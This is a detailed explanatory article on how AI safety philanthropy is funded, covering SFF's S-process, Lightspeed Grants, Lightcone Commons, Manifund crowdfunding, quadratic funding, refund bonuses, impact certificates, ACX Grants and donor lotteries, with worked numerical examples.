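A direct grant therefore works as an advance on money the project would have received, plus insurance in case the round turns it down. The rule also gives grantors a reason to predict what the evaluators will like. A grantor who gives $10,000 each to ten projects gets the $100,000 back to grant again if the round funds them all, but has nothing left if the evaluators dislike them. Regranting is supposed to work because individuals see things that other grantmakers miss, yet a grantor who funds what the evaluators miss can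 lose their budget. As a partial remedy, Habryka encourages funders to add to the budgets of people whose grants turned out well and to refund part of any grant that nearly made the cut, though both depend on the funder choosing to act.

Funders on Lightcone Commons can invite anyone as a grantor and choose to review each grant themselves, have the staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out immediately.

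A project needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round, according to SFF's 2026 call for applications. An evaluator can add a project without one, but over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who make these grants, some of whom are anonymous. An applicant who can't persuade any of them will probably never reach the round's named evaluators. These grantmakers approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, compared with the $14 million to $28 million that SFF planned to give out in its main round.

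### From SFF to Lightspeed Grants

SFF has published its grants for more than six years. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that it allocated $34.33 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI and about $2.5 million for biosecurity. The Future of Life Institute joined Tallinn as a funder for a round in 2023, although Manifund's bulletin describes him as the only funder before 2026.

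For 2026, SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. The main track has six evaluators and half the money. Two smaller tracks have three evaluators each, one for projects that use AI to strengthen freedom and one for projects that use it to empower people with little power. The remaining 30% goes to separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so a sizable part of the budget may have little to do with AI safety.

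Lightspeed Grants opened in June 2023 with a budget of $5 million, mainly from Tallinn. Habryka had spent more than five years making grants at the LTFF and SFF, and thought that both the grants and the experience of applying could be better. He described Lightspeed as a kind of spinoff of SFF that would give Tallinn and other funders competing ways to distribute their money. None of its roughly five evaluators took part in the SFF rounds just before and after it. The application was meant to take one or two hours, and applicants could edit it after submitting it. SFF can't fund an independent researcher who hasn't found a fiscal sponsor, but Lightspeed accepted individuals and arranged a sponsor for those who needed one.

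The venture grants were less successful. Lightspeed had no grantors of its own yet, so it let SFF's grantors use their balances on Lightspeed applicants. In late July, Lightspeed told more than 200 people who had requested both a venture grant and a place in the round, by email, that the period for venture grants had ended. One applicant waited months for a decision because the email bounced.

Lightspeed never ran a second round. In the forum thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Lightcone explained that the work didn't seem to pay well and that giving away millions of dollars didn't combine well with being sued by FTX. The round had taken around eight months of staff time, on top of the evaluators' fees. Tallinn was willing to fund the grants, but funding for the organization that made them was harder to get.

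### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It charges a platform fee, so its fee income grows with the amount of money it moves. It is open to anyone who gives away $100,000 or more a year, and Habryka plans a round every three months.

| | SFF, 2026 | Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Lightcone Commons, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money planned | $20M–$40M | $5M | $15M–$25M in the first round |
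| Evaluators | A new set each round | About five | Habryka's choices, plus any that funders bring |
| Way into the round | Usually a speculation grant | An application | An application, or an evaluator's suggestion |
| Evaluators' reading | Skim everything, form opinions on 50 | – | Whatever they choose |
| Independent researchers | Only with a fiscal sponsor | Yes | Yes |

Most of the changes remove requirements. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and applicants don't need a speculation grant. There are no special tracks, which Habryka thinks are too opinionated for neutral infrastructure, but funders can still advertise for the kind of project they want. Ought, a research nonprofit, sponsors an Epistemics Fund, and people who apply through the form at Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* also enter the ordinary round.

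Lightcone Commons also dropped the special treatment of matching pledges (promises to match what other donors give to a project), which SFF has offered since 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Applicants can still mention a match, and evaluators weigh it like any other evidence.

Lightcone Commons imports recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and the site grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend projects that never applied. It also plans to keep the same evaluators across rounds and give them access to earlier comments about returning applicants. SFF chooses new evaluators each round, and nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year.

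By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had settled its first-round grants and posted a report on what it funded. Its target date was October 23. In its November 1 bulletin, Manifund expected the platform to give $45 million in 2026, about twice what Habryka had projected for the first round. The second round isn't due to finish until January 2027, so either the first was much larger than he expected or Manifund is counting something else, such as direct grants or money that funders have promised for later.

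SFF planned to announce its 2026 main round results in September and its theme round results by the end of November. As of December 2026, it doesn't seem to have published either.

### What SFF's evaluators complained about

SFF's 2026 evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round with roughly 200 applications, or nine minutes per application before subtracting time for meetings and writing. Zach, a first-time main-track evaluator, wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the compulsory tasks alone took much more than 30 hours. For one task, evaluators had an hour to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in it, which allows about 20 seconds per application.

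He didn't think he had read a single application in full. The forms were so long that evaluators often relied on AI summaries, and the software was full of bugs, including one that regularly deleted his changes. He also thought the form put off promising applicants. A commenter used to US medical research grant applications, which can run to more than 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier.

Zach's most interesting complaint is about the curves, because the software uses them to allocate money. One experienced evaluator's curves all reached zero by $1.7 million, so no project could have received more than that from the evaluator's allocation, however large it was. After Zach objected, the evaluator changed some of the curves. An evaluator from the same round, who thought he might be the one Zach meant, said the limit had made more sense in context but endorsed everything Zach wrote.

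Unlike an evaluator who recommends a specific amount, one who draws 50 curves learns what they imply only after the software has combined them with everyone else's, when a mistake can be hard to see. The $1.7 million limit applied to every project, and Zach thought most of the errors were subtler than that. He also believed many evaluators didn't understand how matching pledges worked, since SFF explained the details only at the very end, and he expected that several had left the settings at their defaults.

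He also objected that evaluators didn't have professional grantmakers' knowledge of particular organizations, and that they paid too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money or whether Good Ventures, which funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, would have funded it anyway. He added that evaluators couldn't tell applicants what to expect, because the funders set the budgets at the end.

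Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates SFF, replied to the post that evaluators had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50, and that the app let them divide the rest among themselves. Applications had risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. Zach had said that one bug made a task impossible. It affected three applications, and the developers fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The edit log showed four notes that the software had cut short or reverted, and Ethan offered to send Zach the earlier versions. He also said a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with the serious ones for evaluators' time.

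Ethan's corrections make SFF look less careless than the post does, but evaluators still have little time for each application. Even if an evaluator ignored everything else, 30 hours spread over 50 applications is 36 minutes each, and an evaluator may be directing millions of dollars. The argument about low-effort applications is stronger, because evaluators are already short of time and an easier form would probably make that worse unless SFF also found a better way to sort the applications. Some of the growth in applications was also deliberate. Liron Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, urged his audience to apply to the round in which he was an evaluator.

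Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI and has been an SFF evaluator in four rounds, called Zach's specific criticisms valid in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) but said that his overall view of SFF was still positive. Although he already knew many of the applicants and consistently spent more than 30 hours evaluating, sometimes several times more, he still felt short of time. He counted over 200 applications, even after the speculation grants had filtered out others, and said that nobody could keep track of so many. He wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had also worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every exciting application.

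Zach guessed that SFF's grants had more than half the value that a better process would get from the same budget. He said that SFF was better than having nothing in its place and that it kept decisions close to what the funders want. This evidence is limited to the impressions of three evaluators, two of whom were in the round for the first time or didn't say otherwise, and SFF had not yet decided the 2026 grants when Zach was writing. The second evaluator also withheld his main concern because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a policy in September.

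Lightcone Commons addresses the complaint about workload by letting evaluators specialize, and its estimate of the time needed is more realistic, at 40 to 50 hours initially and 20 to 30 for each later round. Mowshowitz plans to ignore applications outside the areas he knows. At SFF, at least one evaluator was supposed to investigate each application, but on Lightcone Commons, a project on a subject that no evaluator follows may get only a first screening by the staff. Its applicant would then be in much the same position as someone who posts on Manifund and gets no response.

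### Gaming the ranking

The splitting rule leaves room to cheat, which brings back the donor chicken that the software was meant to prevent. Suppose the larger funder in the table guesses that the smaller one will want the project to have $150,000 regardless. If the larger funder leaves the project off its list, the project still gets $150,000, all from the smaller funder, and the larger one has another $75,000 for something else. An evaluator can do the same with a project that colleagues are sure to support.

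Funders can also reduce their share by bringing less money. If the larger funder put $2 million into the round and kept $4 million to give away later, the two would split the first $100,000 evenly. The larger funder would pay $50,000 and the smaller one $100,000, for the same project and total. Nobody would have to misstate what they value, and a funder might have good reasons to keep money out of the round.

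Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but says they can't do so without being obvious, which defeats the purpose. He thinks SFF is unusually good at getting everyone to play honestly and excluding those who don't, and that Lightcone Commons will need to do the same. His argument is strongest for SFF, where everyone looks at the same pool of applications, so an evaluator who praises a project in discussion and then assigns it no value will have to explain why. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators may skip whole subjects, so the others will struggle to tell whether someone left out a popular project because of bad faith, lack of time, or lack of interest.

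Free-riding is also risky when nobody knows the final budgets. An evaluator who drops a good project because they expect a colleague to fund it may find that the funders gave the colleague very little. Lightcone Commons reduces this risk for free-riders. Its funders can see the evaluators' rankings by default and simulate how they and others would split the cost of a grant, which also shows them how much they could save by free-riding. They can keep adjusting the split until everyone approves. The safeguard is that the same few people expect to meet again every three months, so a funder who repeatedly leaves others to pay will become known for it.

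Evaluators may be more tempted to oversell their judgment than to misstate their rankings, because how much they allocate depends on how much the funders trust them, and Lightcone Commons also pays them a percentage of it. *SFF is very suboptimal* points out that SFF evaluators also have to put in more time if they want more influence. Some of this competition is useful, since it gives funders written reasons and recorded debates. But it rewards people who argue well, and a busy funder who has spent ten hours reading may not be able to tell a good arguer from a good judge of projects.

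### The evaluators

The S-process is attractive because it lets people with different views each fund what they think is best. This only helps if their views differ, because two evaluators who rank projects alike split the cost of the same grants, and the money they save goes to the next projects on nearly the same list.

Past rounds give mixed evidence on whether evaluators come from a closed circle. SFF changes its evaluators each time, and Zach complained that most of them had never done the job before, so inexperience seems to be at least as big a problem there. Mowshowitz is an exception, having served in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026. SFF has also recruited separate evaluators for its smaller tracks and theme rounds, and Lightspeed found a completely different set for its own round.

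Lightcone Commons started with a tighter group. Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and Nate Soares is its president. Caleb Parikh heads the LTFF, where Habryka also made grants. Mowshowitz came from SFF, and the others are Habryka himself, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI and the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Habryka also listed people he would like to add, none of whom had agreed. They include Richard Ngo and Gavin Leech, both Manifund regrantors, as well as a journalist, a hedge fund manager and a former program director in AI safety at Coefficient Giving, so he isn't looking only among his colleagues. But the same people may well evaluate a project again after turning it down through another channel.

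Funders can bring in evaluators, and Habryka picks the rest. A funder who knows nobody in the field will mostly be choosing among Habryka's picks. His staff also read every application before the evaluators do and give it a star rating. A commenter on the launch post asked whether those ratings would steer money according to the staff's own criteria. They easily could, because evaluators don't have to read every application and will need some way to decide which ones to open.

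The first round had a more specific conflict of interest. The LTFF contributed around $2 million of its donors' money, and Habryka and Parikh were both evaluators. The fund presented this as an advantage because people who had managed the LTFF would still help decide where its remaining money went. Lightcone waived its fees on the contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter supported the move but said the bigger issue was bias about where the money goes, which waiving a fee does not fix.

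## Crowdfunding, matching formulas and payment for past results

Crowdfunding has no evaluators, so each donor reads a project's public page and decides alone whether to fund it. Small donors usually know less than a regrantor would, and each can hope that someone else will pay. Economists and bloggers have proposed remedies for both problems, and Manifund has tried several, mostly on a small scale.

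### A project page on Manifund

Manifund began taking public proposals in 2023 and called the program a "Kickstarter for charitable projects". Regrantors and members of the public give on the same page. Applicants explain their project and set a funding goal, and the site shows how much they have raised. The page for an early appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, which had raised $82,005 of its $1 million goal at the time, described at length what the team had built over the previous seven years.

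In some of Manifund's themed rounds, applicants have also set the minimum amount their project needs to go ahead. A researcher who needs $30,000 to leave a job can't do much with $4,000, and the donors would probably rather have their money back. The themed rounds close on a fixed date, while the general call for proposals is always open.

Visitors can question the applicant in public comments under the proposal. Brian Wang, who wanted money to design antivirals, called his discussion there with the regrantor Joel Becker "a breath of fresh air". A public proposal can also attract other funders. Ryan Kidd told Manifund that someone had offered to discuss funding his program, MATS, after seeing its proposal on the site.

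By the end of 2023, people had posted 150 proposals on Manifund. About 40 individuals with no previous connection to the platform had given these projects $95,000, a little under 5% of the money Manifund granted that year. Regrantors often gave more than the public, even to projects that attracted public donations. MATS, for example, raised $190,000 from eight sources, including $150,000 from one regrantor, Tristan Hume of Anthropic.

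Manifund rated the program 6 out of 10. Its staff constantly had to screen proposals, many of which looked weak, and the regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. The proposals that spread furthest had little to do with AI. A plan to prevent tooth decay with engineered bacteria reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum, and a plan for anti-mosquito drones drew a burst of small donations after it went viral on Twitter. Both are much easier to explain to a stranger than most technical AI safety research.

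### Lightcone's yearly appeal

Lightcone Infrastructure raises money from the public more easily because many of its donors already use what it makes. Besides running LessWrong and Lighthaven, it designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligent AI. It also has an unusual need for individual donors. Eli Rose, who had worked on Coefficient Giving's earlier grants to Lightcone, said Good Ventures had stopped funding this area before his team decided whether to continue. He thought people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of the best places to donate.

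In its fundraiser at the end of 2024, Lightcone asked for $3 million, partly to cover two annual interest payments of $1 million on Lighthaven. The fundraiser raised just over $2 million. Grants from SFF and another fund in mid-2025 helped Lightcone make the interest payment it had put off.

A year later, Habryka asked for $2 million to keep Lightcone running through 2026 and hoped for $3 million. He expected to shut it down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Scott Alexander shared the appeal with his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, just above the shutdown threshold. The total may be higher, since Lightcone also takes donations through charities in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

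Many of the gifts were large by the standards of crowdfunding. Lightcone offers donors a T-shirt for gifts above $1,000, a plaque above $2,000 and a named room or gazebo above $20,000. One individual gave $100,000, largely out of respect for Habryka's judgment, according to *My 2025 donations so far* (2025). The donor discouraged others from giving unless they already had a few million dollars.

SFF promised to add 12.5% to donations to Lightcone, up to $325,000. The rate would have been 25%, but Tallinn had advanced Lightcone money for its legal settlement with the FTX estate and is withholding half of what SFF recommends until he recovers $1.29 million. The match can't have prompted the $100,000 gift, because the donor didn't know about it at the time. For donors who did know, an extra 12.5 cents per dollar is a fairly weak reason to give more.

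Some donors explained their gifts as payment for something they had used. One gave $3,000, choosing the amount so that Lightcone would have enough for LessWrong if every user followed a similar policy. That donor thought money beyond what Lightcone needed to avoid deep cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Others wanted to support LessWrong but not its new features, or Lighthaven but not LessWrong, which an appeal for the whole organization doesn't allow.

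Most readers don't follow the policy of the donor who gave $3,000, but they can still use LessWrong. Economists call such a resource a public good, and quadratic funding and refund bonuses are both meant to get people to pay for public goods voluntarily.

### Quadratic funding

SFF's match adds the same percentage to every gift. Quadratic funding adds more when the same amount of money comes from more people. To find a project's total, take the square root of each gift, add up the roots, and square the result:

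total = (√gift 1 + √gift 2 + √gift 3 + …)²

A matching fund pays the difference between this total and what the donors gave.

| Gifts | Donors give | Sum of square roots | Project receives | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gift of $100 | $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| Four gifts of $25 | $100 | 20 | $400 | $300 |
| 100 gifts of $1 | $100 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

When everyone gives the same amount, the formula multiplies their money by the number of donors.

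The square roots remove the incentive to let others pay. Suppose a website has 100 readers, and each would get one cent's worth of benefit from another dollar in its budget. Together they would get a dollar's worth, so the dollar is just worth spending, but no reader will give a dollar to get back a cent. Now suppose each reader has given $1 under the formula. If one of them gives slightly more, the website's total rises by 100 times the increase, because the rate is the sum of all the square roots (100) divided by the square root of that reader's own gift (1). At that rate, an extra dollar from one reader brings that reader a dollar's worth of benefit, so the reader gives as much as the whole group would want.

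This argument assumes that donors spend their own money and act independently, and that the matching fund can pay whatever the formula requires. Actual rounds have a fixed pool and divide it in proportion to the formula's totals. If the first and last projects in the table shared a pool of $1,000, the one with 100 donors would get about $990 and the other about $10. A donor's extra dollar then attracts much less matching money than it would in theory, and most of that money comes out of another project's share.

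Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, was using quadratic funding by 2019. In *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compared the round's results with the Ethereum Foundation's grants. The crowd had ranked an educational site second, while the foundation mostly funded technology, and he concluded that the foundation had undervalued education and community work. This is one person's judgment, but a crowd of users should be good at catching that kind of mistake.

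Manifund tried the formula in August 2024, when its *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* offered $200,000 from an anonymous donor to projects that had helped people in the effective altruism movement. Manifund first gave members of the movement $100 to $800 each to direct to projects, up to $100,000 in total. Members earned this money in $100 steps, for example by volunteering at a conference or working full time at an effective altruist organization. Manifund then divided another $100,000 among the projects by the quadratic formula.

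According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, the round had 340 participants. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, one participant describes spending a couple of "fun date nights" with a partner deciding how to give away $600 and taking notes on most of the projects. The partner had no money to give because others had claimed it all first. Both thought the round drew on knowledge that the effective altruism movement mostly leaves unused.

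The round was a good way to collect opinions but a poor test of the theory, because people were giving away money that Manifund had just handed them and nobody had to decide whether a project was worth their own $100. A Manifund account that appears to have held the matching money paid $2,566 to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, and $64 to an AI safety reading group. 80,000 Hours has helped far more people, and the formula favors projects with many supporters. That is reasonable for a shared resource like LessWrong, but it would be a strange way to choose between two research agendas that only a few dozen people understand.

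The formula is also easy to exploit. A $100 donation from one account gets no match, but the same $100 split among 100 accounts gets $9,900. Checking identities doesn't solve the problem, because 100 real people can agree to back the same project, or one person can give each of them a dollar to donate. Before Manifund's round, a commenter asked how it would check people's claims to have organized local groups, and what would stop someone from opening 100 accounts. Manifund wasn't especially worried. With at most $800 per person and a fixed pool, a cheat could take only a limited amount, though all of it would come from the other projects.

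### Refund bonuses

Kickstarter returns donors' money if a campaign misses its target, an arrangement economists call an assurance contract. This protects people from paying for a half-funded project, but they can still hold back and hope that others will fund it.

A dominant assurance contract also pays donors a bonus if the campaign fails. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* describes a village that needs a road. Ten villagers each value the road at $15, and it costs $90. Pledging takes $1 worth of trouble for each of them. If all ten pledge, they pay $9 each and come out $5 ahead. But one villager, Frank, does better by not pledging, because if the other nine pay for the road, he gets $15 of benefit for free, and if they don't, he avoids $1 of trouble.

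Bob, who wants to build the road, can change this by putting up $20 of his own money and promising to build only if all ten villagers pledge. Under the scheme in *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, if anyone doesn't pledge, Bob returns the pledges and divides the $20 among those who made them.

| What the other nine do | Frank pledges | Frank stays out |
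|---|---|---|
| All pledge | Gains $5 | Gains nothing, no road |
| At least one stays out | Gains $1.22 to $19 | Gains nothing, no road |

Frank now does better by pledging, no matter what the others do, so pledging is what economists call a dominant strategy. If everyone reasons this way, the village gets its road and Bob keeps his $20.

The bonus has worked in laboratory experiments. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, tested a bonus offered only to people who contributed early. It was very effective at attracting early contributions and raised the success rate. This version also costs the organizer less when a campaign fails. Tabarrok and his co-authors have since argued that a bonus signals a project's quality to investors. Small backers can't check a project as a bank would, but an entrepreneur with a strong project is less likely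 to have to pay the bonus, and so is more willing to offer one. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024) introduces this idea and reports an experiment that supports it.

It's less clear that either result carries over to AI safety. The village example depends on every villager being needed. In a campaign with hundreds of donors and a target in dollars, Frank can reasonably assume that his $9 won't decide the outcome, so he is again tempted not to give. Offering a bonus would also show only that a charity expects to reach its target. For a company, that has some connection to whether investors will make money, but a charity can reach its target by being popular. Someone also has to fund the bonus, which is hard for a two-person project with no money.

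In early 2024, Manifund listed dominant assurance contracts among the mechanisms it might try, but it doesn't seem to have run one.

### Paying after the results are in

Retroactive funders pay for a project once its results are known, so they don't have to predict whether it will work. But most projects need money before they have results, and one way to raise it is with an impact certificate. The founder sells investors shares in the credit for the project, and if the project succeeds, a retroactive funder buys the certificate from whoever holds it.

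Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 for a project that has a 50% chance of producing something a funder would value at $50,000. An investor pays $20,000 for 80% of the certificate, and the researcher keeps 20%. If the project works, the funder pays $50,000, of which the investor gets $40,000 and the researcher gets $10,000. If it fails, the funder pays nothing. On average the investor breaks even, so at this price the certificate will appeal mainly to people who think the chance of success is higher than 50%, perhaps because they know the researcher.

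The funder's average payment is $25,000, more than the $20,000 a direct grant would have cost. Certificates can save the funder money only if investors choose better projects than the funder would have, by enough to cover the difference. They also shift the risk of failure, which a grantmaker normally carries, to the investors.

### The Astral Codex Ten rounds

Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and Manifold Markets opened the first trading round in March 2023. In *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, Alexander committed $20,000 to buying certificates in forecasting projects and warned investors about the risk. Investors funded 18 projects, and about six months later five judges estimated what each was worth.

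The best investment was in Max Morawski's classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Morawski expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the project at $7,500. All of that went to the investor who had bought the whole certificate for $300. William Howard did better than Morawski by keeping 25% of Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet in a prediction market. He was due $2,300, and his investors turned $4,000 into $6,900.

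Most investors lost money. By the judges' median valuations, only the investor in Morawski's classes made a profit, and Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two other projects they liked. Alexander's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, on Astral Codex Ten, reported $33,220 of investment and $21,125 to $31,125 of charitable value, although a recount in the comments put the investment at about $26,000. Alexander was pleased that the market had worked at all and rated it 4 out of 10, while Manifund rated the same round 7.

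The losses concerned Alexander less than the investors' choices. Investors put $8,000, more than they gave any other project, into subsidies for a prediction market that the judges considered of little value. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the round. Alexander pointed out that in an ordinary grant round, the founder could have asked for his costs and received them.

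Another project, Devansh Mehta's certificate market for investigative journalism in India, wasn't finished when the judges had to value it. Four judges recommended fairly small amounts and one $50,000, so the median was $1,000. Alexander thought the round had failed Mehta, because judges who were supposed to reward results had gone back to guessing. He offered to let Mehta and his main investor wait, and to pay up to $10,000 if the project eventually succeeded.

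Manifund then tried certificates in a fund that supported projects for Manifold's users. It offered to buy certificates each month, but nobody accepted before the last month because each offer covered only the work done so far. Its staff also took part in fewer evaluations each month. The fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, and the best of them had received no investment beforehand, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. Certificates for essay contests did worse because the work was already done and investors had little reason to get involved.

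The largest trial was part of ACX Grants, Alexander's program of small grants for charitable and scientific projects. In the 2024 round, he directly funded 33 projects with $1.35 million. Applicants he turned down could sell certificates instead, according to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024*. Five funders, including SFF and the LTFF, agreed to consider buying the certificates a year later. They would evaluate each finished project as if it were a grant proposal for a project certain to succeed.

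Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. Manifund had trouble attracting investors, and it gave 24 people $500 each to invest halfway through. One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, funded these budgets, which came to about $17,000 including an extra $5,000 for one participant, so as much as a third of the investment may have come from a giveaway. Most participants enjoyed taking part, but some found the auctions extremely confusing or disliked being asked to look for profit. Anyone could invest, but they could only give their winnings to charity, which removes much of the usual reason to study an investment carefully.

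The pool of projects was also a problem. Alexander had already funded the obviously good ones, so investors were choosing among the rest, which ranged from chicken welfare law to an online Turing test. Manifund found some excellent projects among them, but this was a very unattractive market for a first-time investor.

The buyers were slow too. When Alexander announced the 2025 round on Astral Codex Ten, he admitted he had forgotten about the certificate holders until Chen reminded him, and he invited them to apply for their final payment. That autumn, *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 grants from 654 applications, but Alexander still hadn't dealt with the certificates. One of the promised buyers, the LTFF, has since closed. Investors who can't tell when a buyer will pay, or whether the buyer will still exist, have reason to offer founders very little for a certificate.

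ACX Grants went back to making mostly ordinary grants. A few of its 2025 grants were for AI safety, including $65,000 to Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, and $15,000 for research on whether language models can accurately report how they make decisions. Alexander also planned to give some start-ups money in return for a claim on future shares, because some earlier grantees had become valuable companies. He expected the next round in late 2026 or early 2027.

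### Manifund's view in 2026

Chen was still interested in impact markets in 2026, when he proposed a conference session on them, but nobody signed up. The speakers at the conference included Alexander, Habryka, Critch and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who helped originate the idea of impact markets.

He concluded from the trials that Manifund had been wrong to expect small demonstrations to prove the idea, because certificates weren't worth the complication at that scale. Few people can judge an early project the way a good start-up investor would, and coordinating founders, investors and buyers takes a lot of work for a few thousand dollars. He thought AI might reduce some of that work by making unusual assets easier to price.

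Chen now thinks that many founders should start a company instead of a charity. A funder like AISTOF can buy shares in the company, and a large funder like Coefficient Giving can later pay it for its work or promise to buy what it produces. Company law already settles who owns what and how to pay people, so nobody has to invent a new kind of share. Jueyan Zhang has invested this way through Manifund.

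Shares solve the legal problem but don't supply a buyer, which Manifund described in its 2023 review as the hardest part to find. A company doing safety research that no customer will pay for still needs a philanthropist to reward it afterwards, and its early investors have to guess whether one will. A commenter on Chen's proposal said it was close to what they had always understood an impact market to be, with a different legal framework, as long as the later funders made their rules for paying reasonably clear. Shares fit best where a company has customers besides philanthropists, as a security software company might, but such companies also have a reason to shift their work toward what those customers want.

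Chen still considers impact markets the best system he knows for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, and thinks the growth of AI wealth makes this a good time to return to them. Much of the best-known safety work happens in charities like METR, MATS and Lightcone, which have no shares to sell. Manifund plans to start with demonstrations in pretend dollars for these charities, hoping that donors will come to trust its estimates of what past work was worth. This avoids the cost of running a real market, but it also delays finding out whether any large funder will pay real money for finished work.

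## Donor lotteries

Crowdfunding leaves each donor to research projects alone, which is a lot of work for a small gift. In a donor lottery, donors pool their gifts, and only the winner, who chooses where the pool goes, has to do this research. The gifts are final from the start, so the winner can't keep any of the money and the losers can't get theirs back.

*Creating donor advised fund lottery* (Shulman, 2016) compares donor lotteries with ordinary gambling. A small donor who wants a chance to direct a large sum could go to a casino, but the operator's profits and, above all, taxes would take a substantial cut. Constructing a similar bet from financial derivatives is too much work for a small gift. A lottery among donors can run with little or no cut.

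A donor lottery combines many people's gifts, as a pooled fund such as the LTFF does, but it picks one of the donors at random to decide where the money goes. Fund managers have the job because someone thought they would be good at it, and donors pick regrantors for the same reason.

### What a ticket is worth

Suppose a donor puts a gift *c* into a pot of size *P*. The chance of winning is *c*/*P*, and the winner directs *P*, so on average the donor directs

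(*c*/*P*) × *P* = *c*

On average, each donor gets to allocate the same amount they gave, so any gain has to come from what the winner can do with a large sum that a small donor can't do with a small one.

Suppose a donor puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot, and 50 hours of research would let them do 20% more good with whatever amount they direct.

| | Researches alone | Enters the lottery |
|---|---|---|
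| Amount directed | $5,000 for certain | 5% chance of $100,000 |
| Average amount directed | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Hours of research | 50 | 50 after winning, otherwise none |
| Average hours | 50 | 2.5 |
| Average gain in value | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Research adds $20 of value per hour for someone giving $5,000 alone and $400 per hour for the lottery winner. Most people with $5,000 to give would therefore sensibly skip the research if they gave alone. A donor whose time is worth $50 an hour would gain nothing by researching alone, but by entering the lottery would on average gain $1,000 for $125 worth of time. In practice, a lottery probably saves donors few hours and mainly leads to research that nobody would otherwise have done.

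A large sum can also buy things that a small one can't. One commenter on a forum post about lotteries pointed out that a charity can use $200,000 to hire someone, whereas $2,000 may sit in its bank account until it receives more.

The 20% is only an assumption, and a donor who would follow the same charity evaluator after winning gains almost nothing.

### The guarantor

A guarantor, usually a wealthy donor, fixes the size of the pot in advance, so donors know when they enter how much the winner will direct, regardless of turnout. In an example from Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*, Alice gives $20,000, Bob gives $10,000 and Carol gives $30,000 to a lottery with a $100,000 pot. Their chances of winning are 20%, 10% and 30%, and the guarantor has the remaining 40% chance.

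If one of the three wins, the guarantor adds $40,000. If none of them does, the guarantor directs their $60,000. The guarantor's expected payment (60% of $40,000) and expected gain (40% of $60,000) are both $24,000, so on average the guarantor breaks even.

If a fourth donor, Dave, then gives $50,000, his first $40,000 fills the pot and the other $10,000 starts a second pot of the same size. His total chance of winning is still 50%. The same winning number decides both pots, and his tickets cover different numbers in each, so he can't win twice. The guarantor never has to cover more than one pot, however many people enter.

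The number comes from the Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers run by NIST, the US standards agency, so anyone can check the draw.

### From a private arrangement to Giving What We Can

Paul Christiano backed the first lottery with his own donor-advised fund. Under the original terms, each $1,000 bought a 1% chance to direct $99,000, and Christiano would direct the remaining $1,000 of the $100,000 pot as compensation for the risk to his account. Eighteen people entered with a total of $45,650. He then changed the terms so that one of them was sure to win and could make a second bet to reach $100,000.

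The arrangement relied on trust, because no contract bound Christiano or the charity that held his account to follow the winner's wishes. Christiano published a digital fingerprint of the terms in *Donor lottery details* (2017) to make it hard for anyone to change them after the draw. Many of the entrants knew him or each other. Eight worked for, had worked for, or advised the charity evaluator GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, so even people close to professional grantmaking saw a point in entering. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won in January 2017. His $5,050 gift had given him an 11% chance.

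Shulman and Christiano asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to run the next lottery. EA Funds later ran the lotteries, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, took over at the end of 2021. Giving What We Can lists 16 draws after the first one.

| Draw | Pots | Result, where known |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave won |
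| January 2019 | $100,000 and $500,000 | Ross Rheingans-Yoo won one |
| January 2020 | $100,000 and $500,000 | – |
| January 2021 | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 | – |
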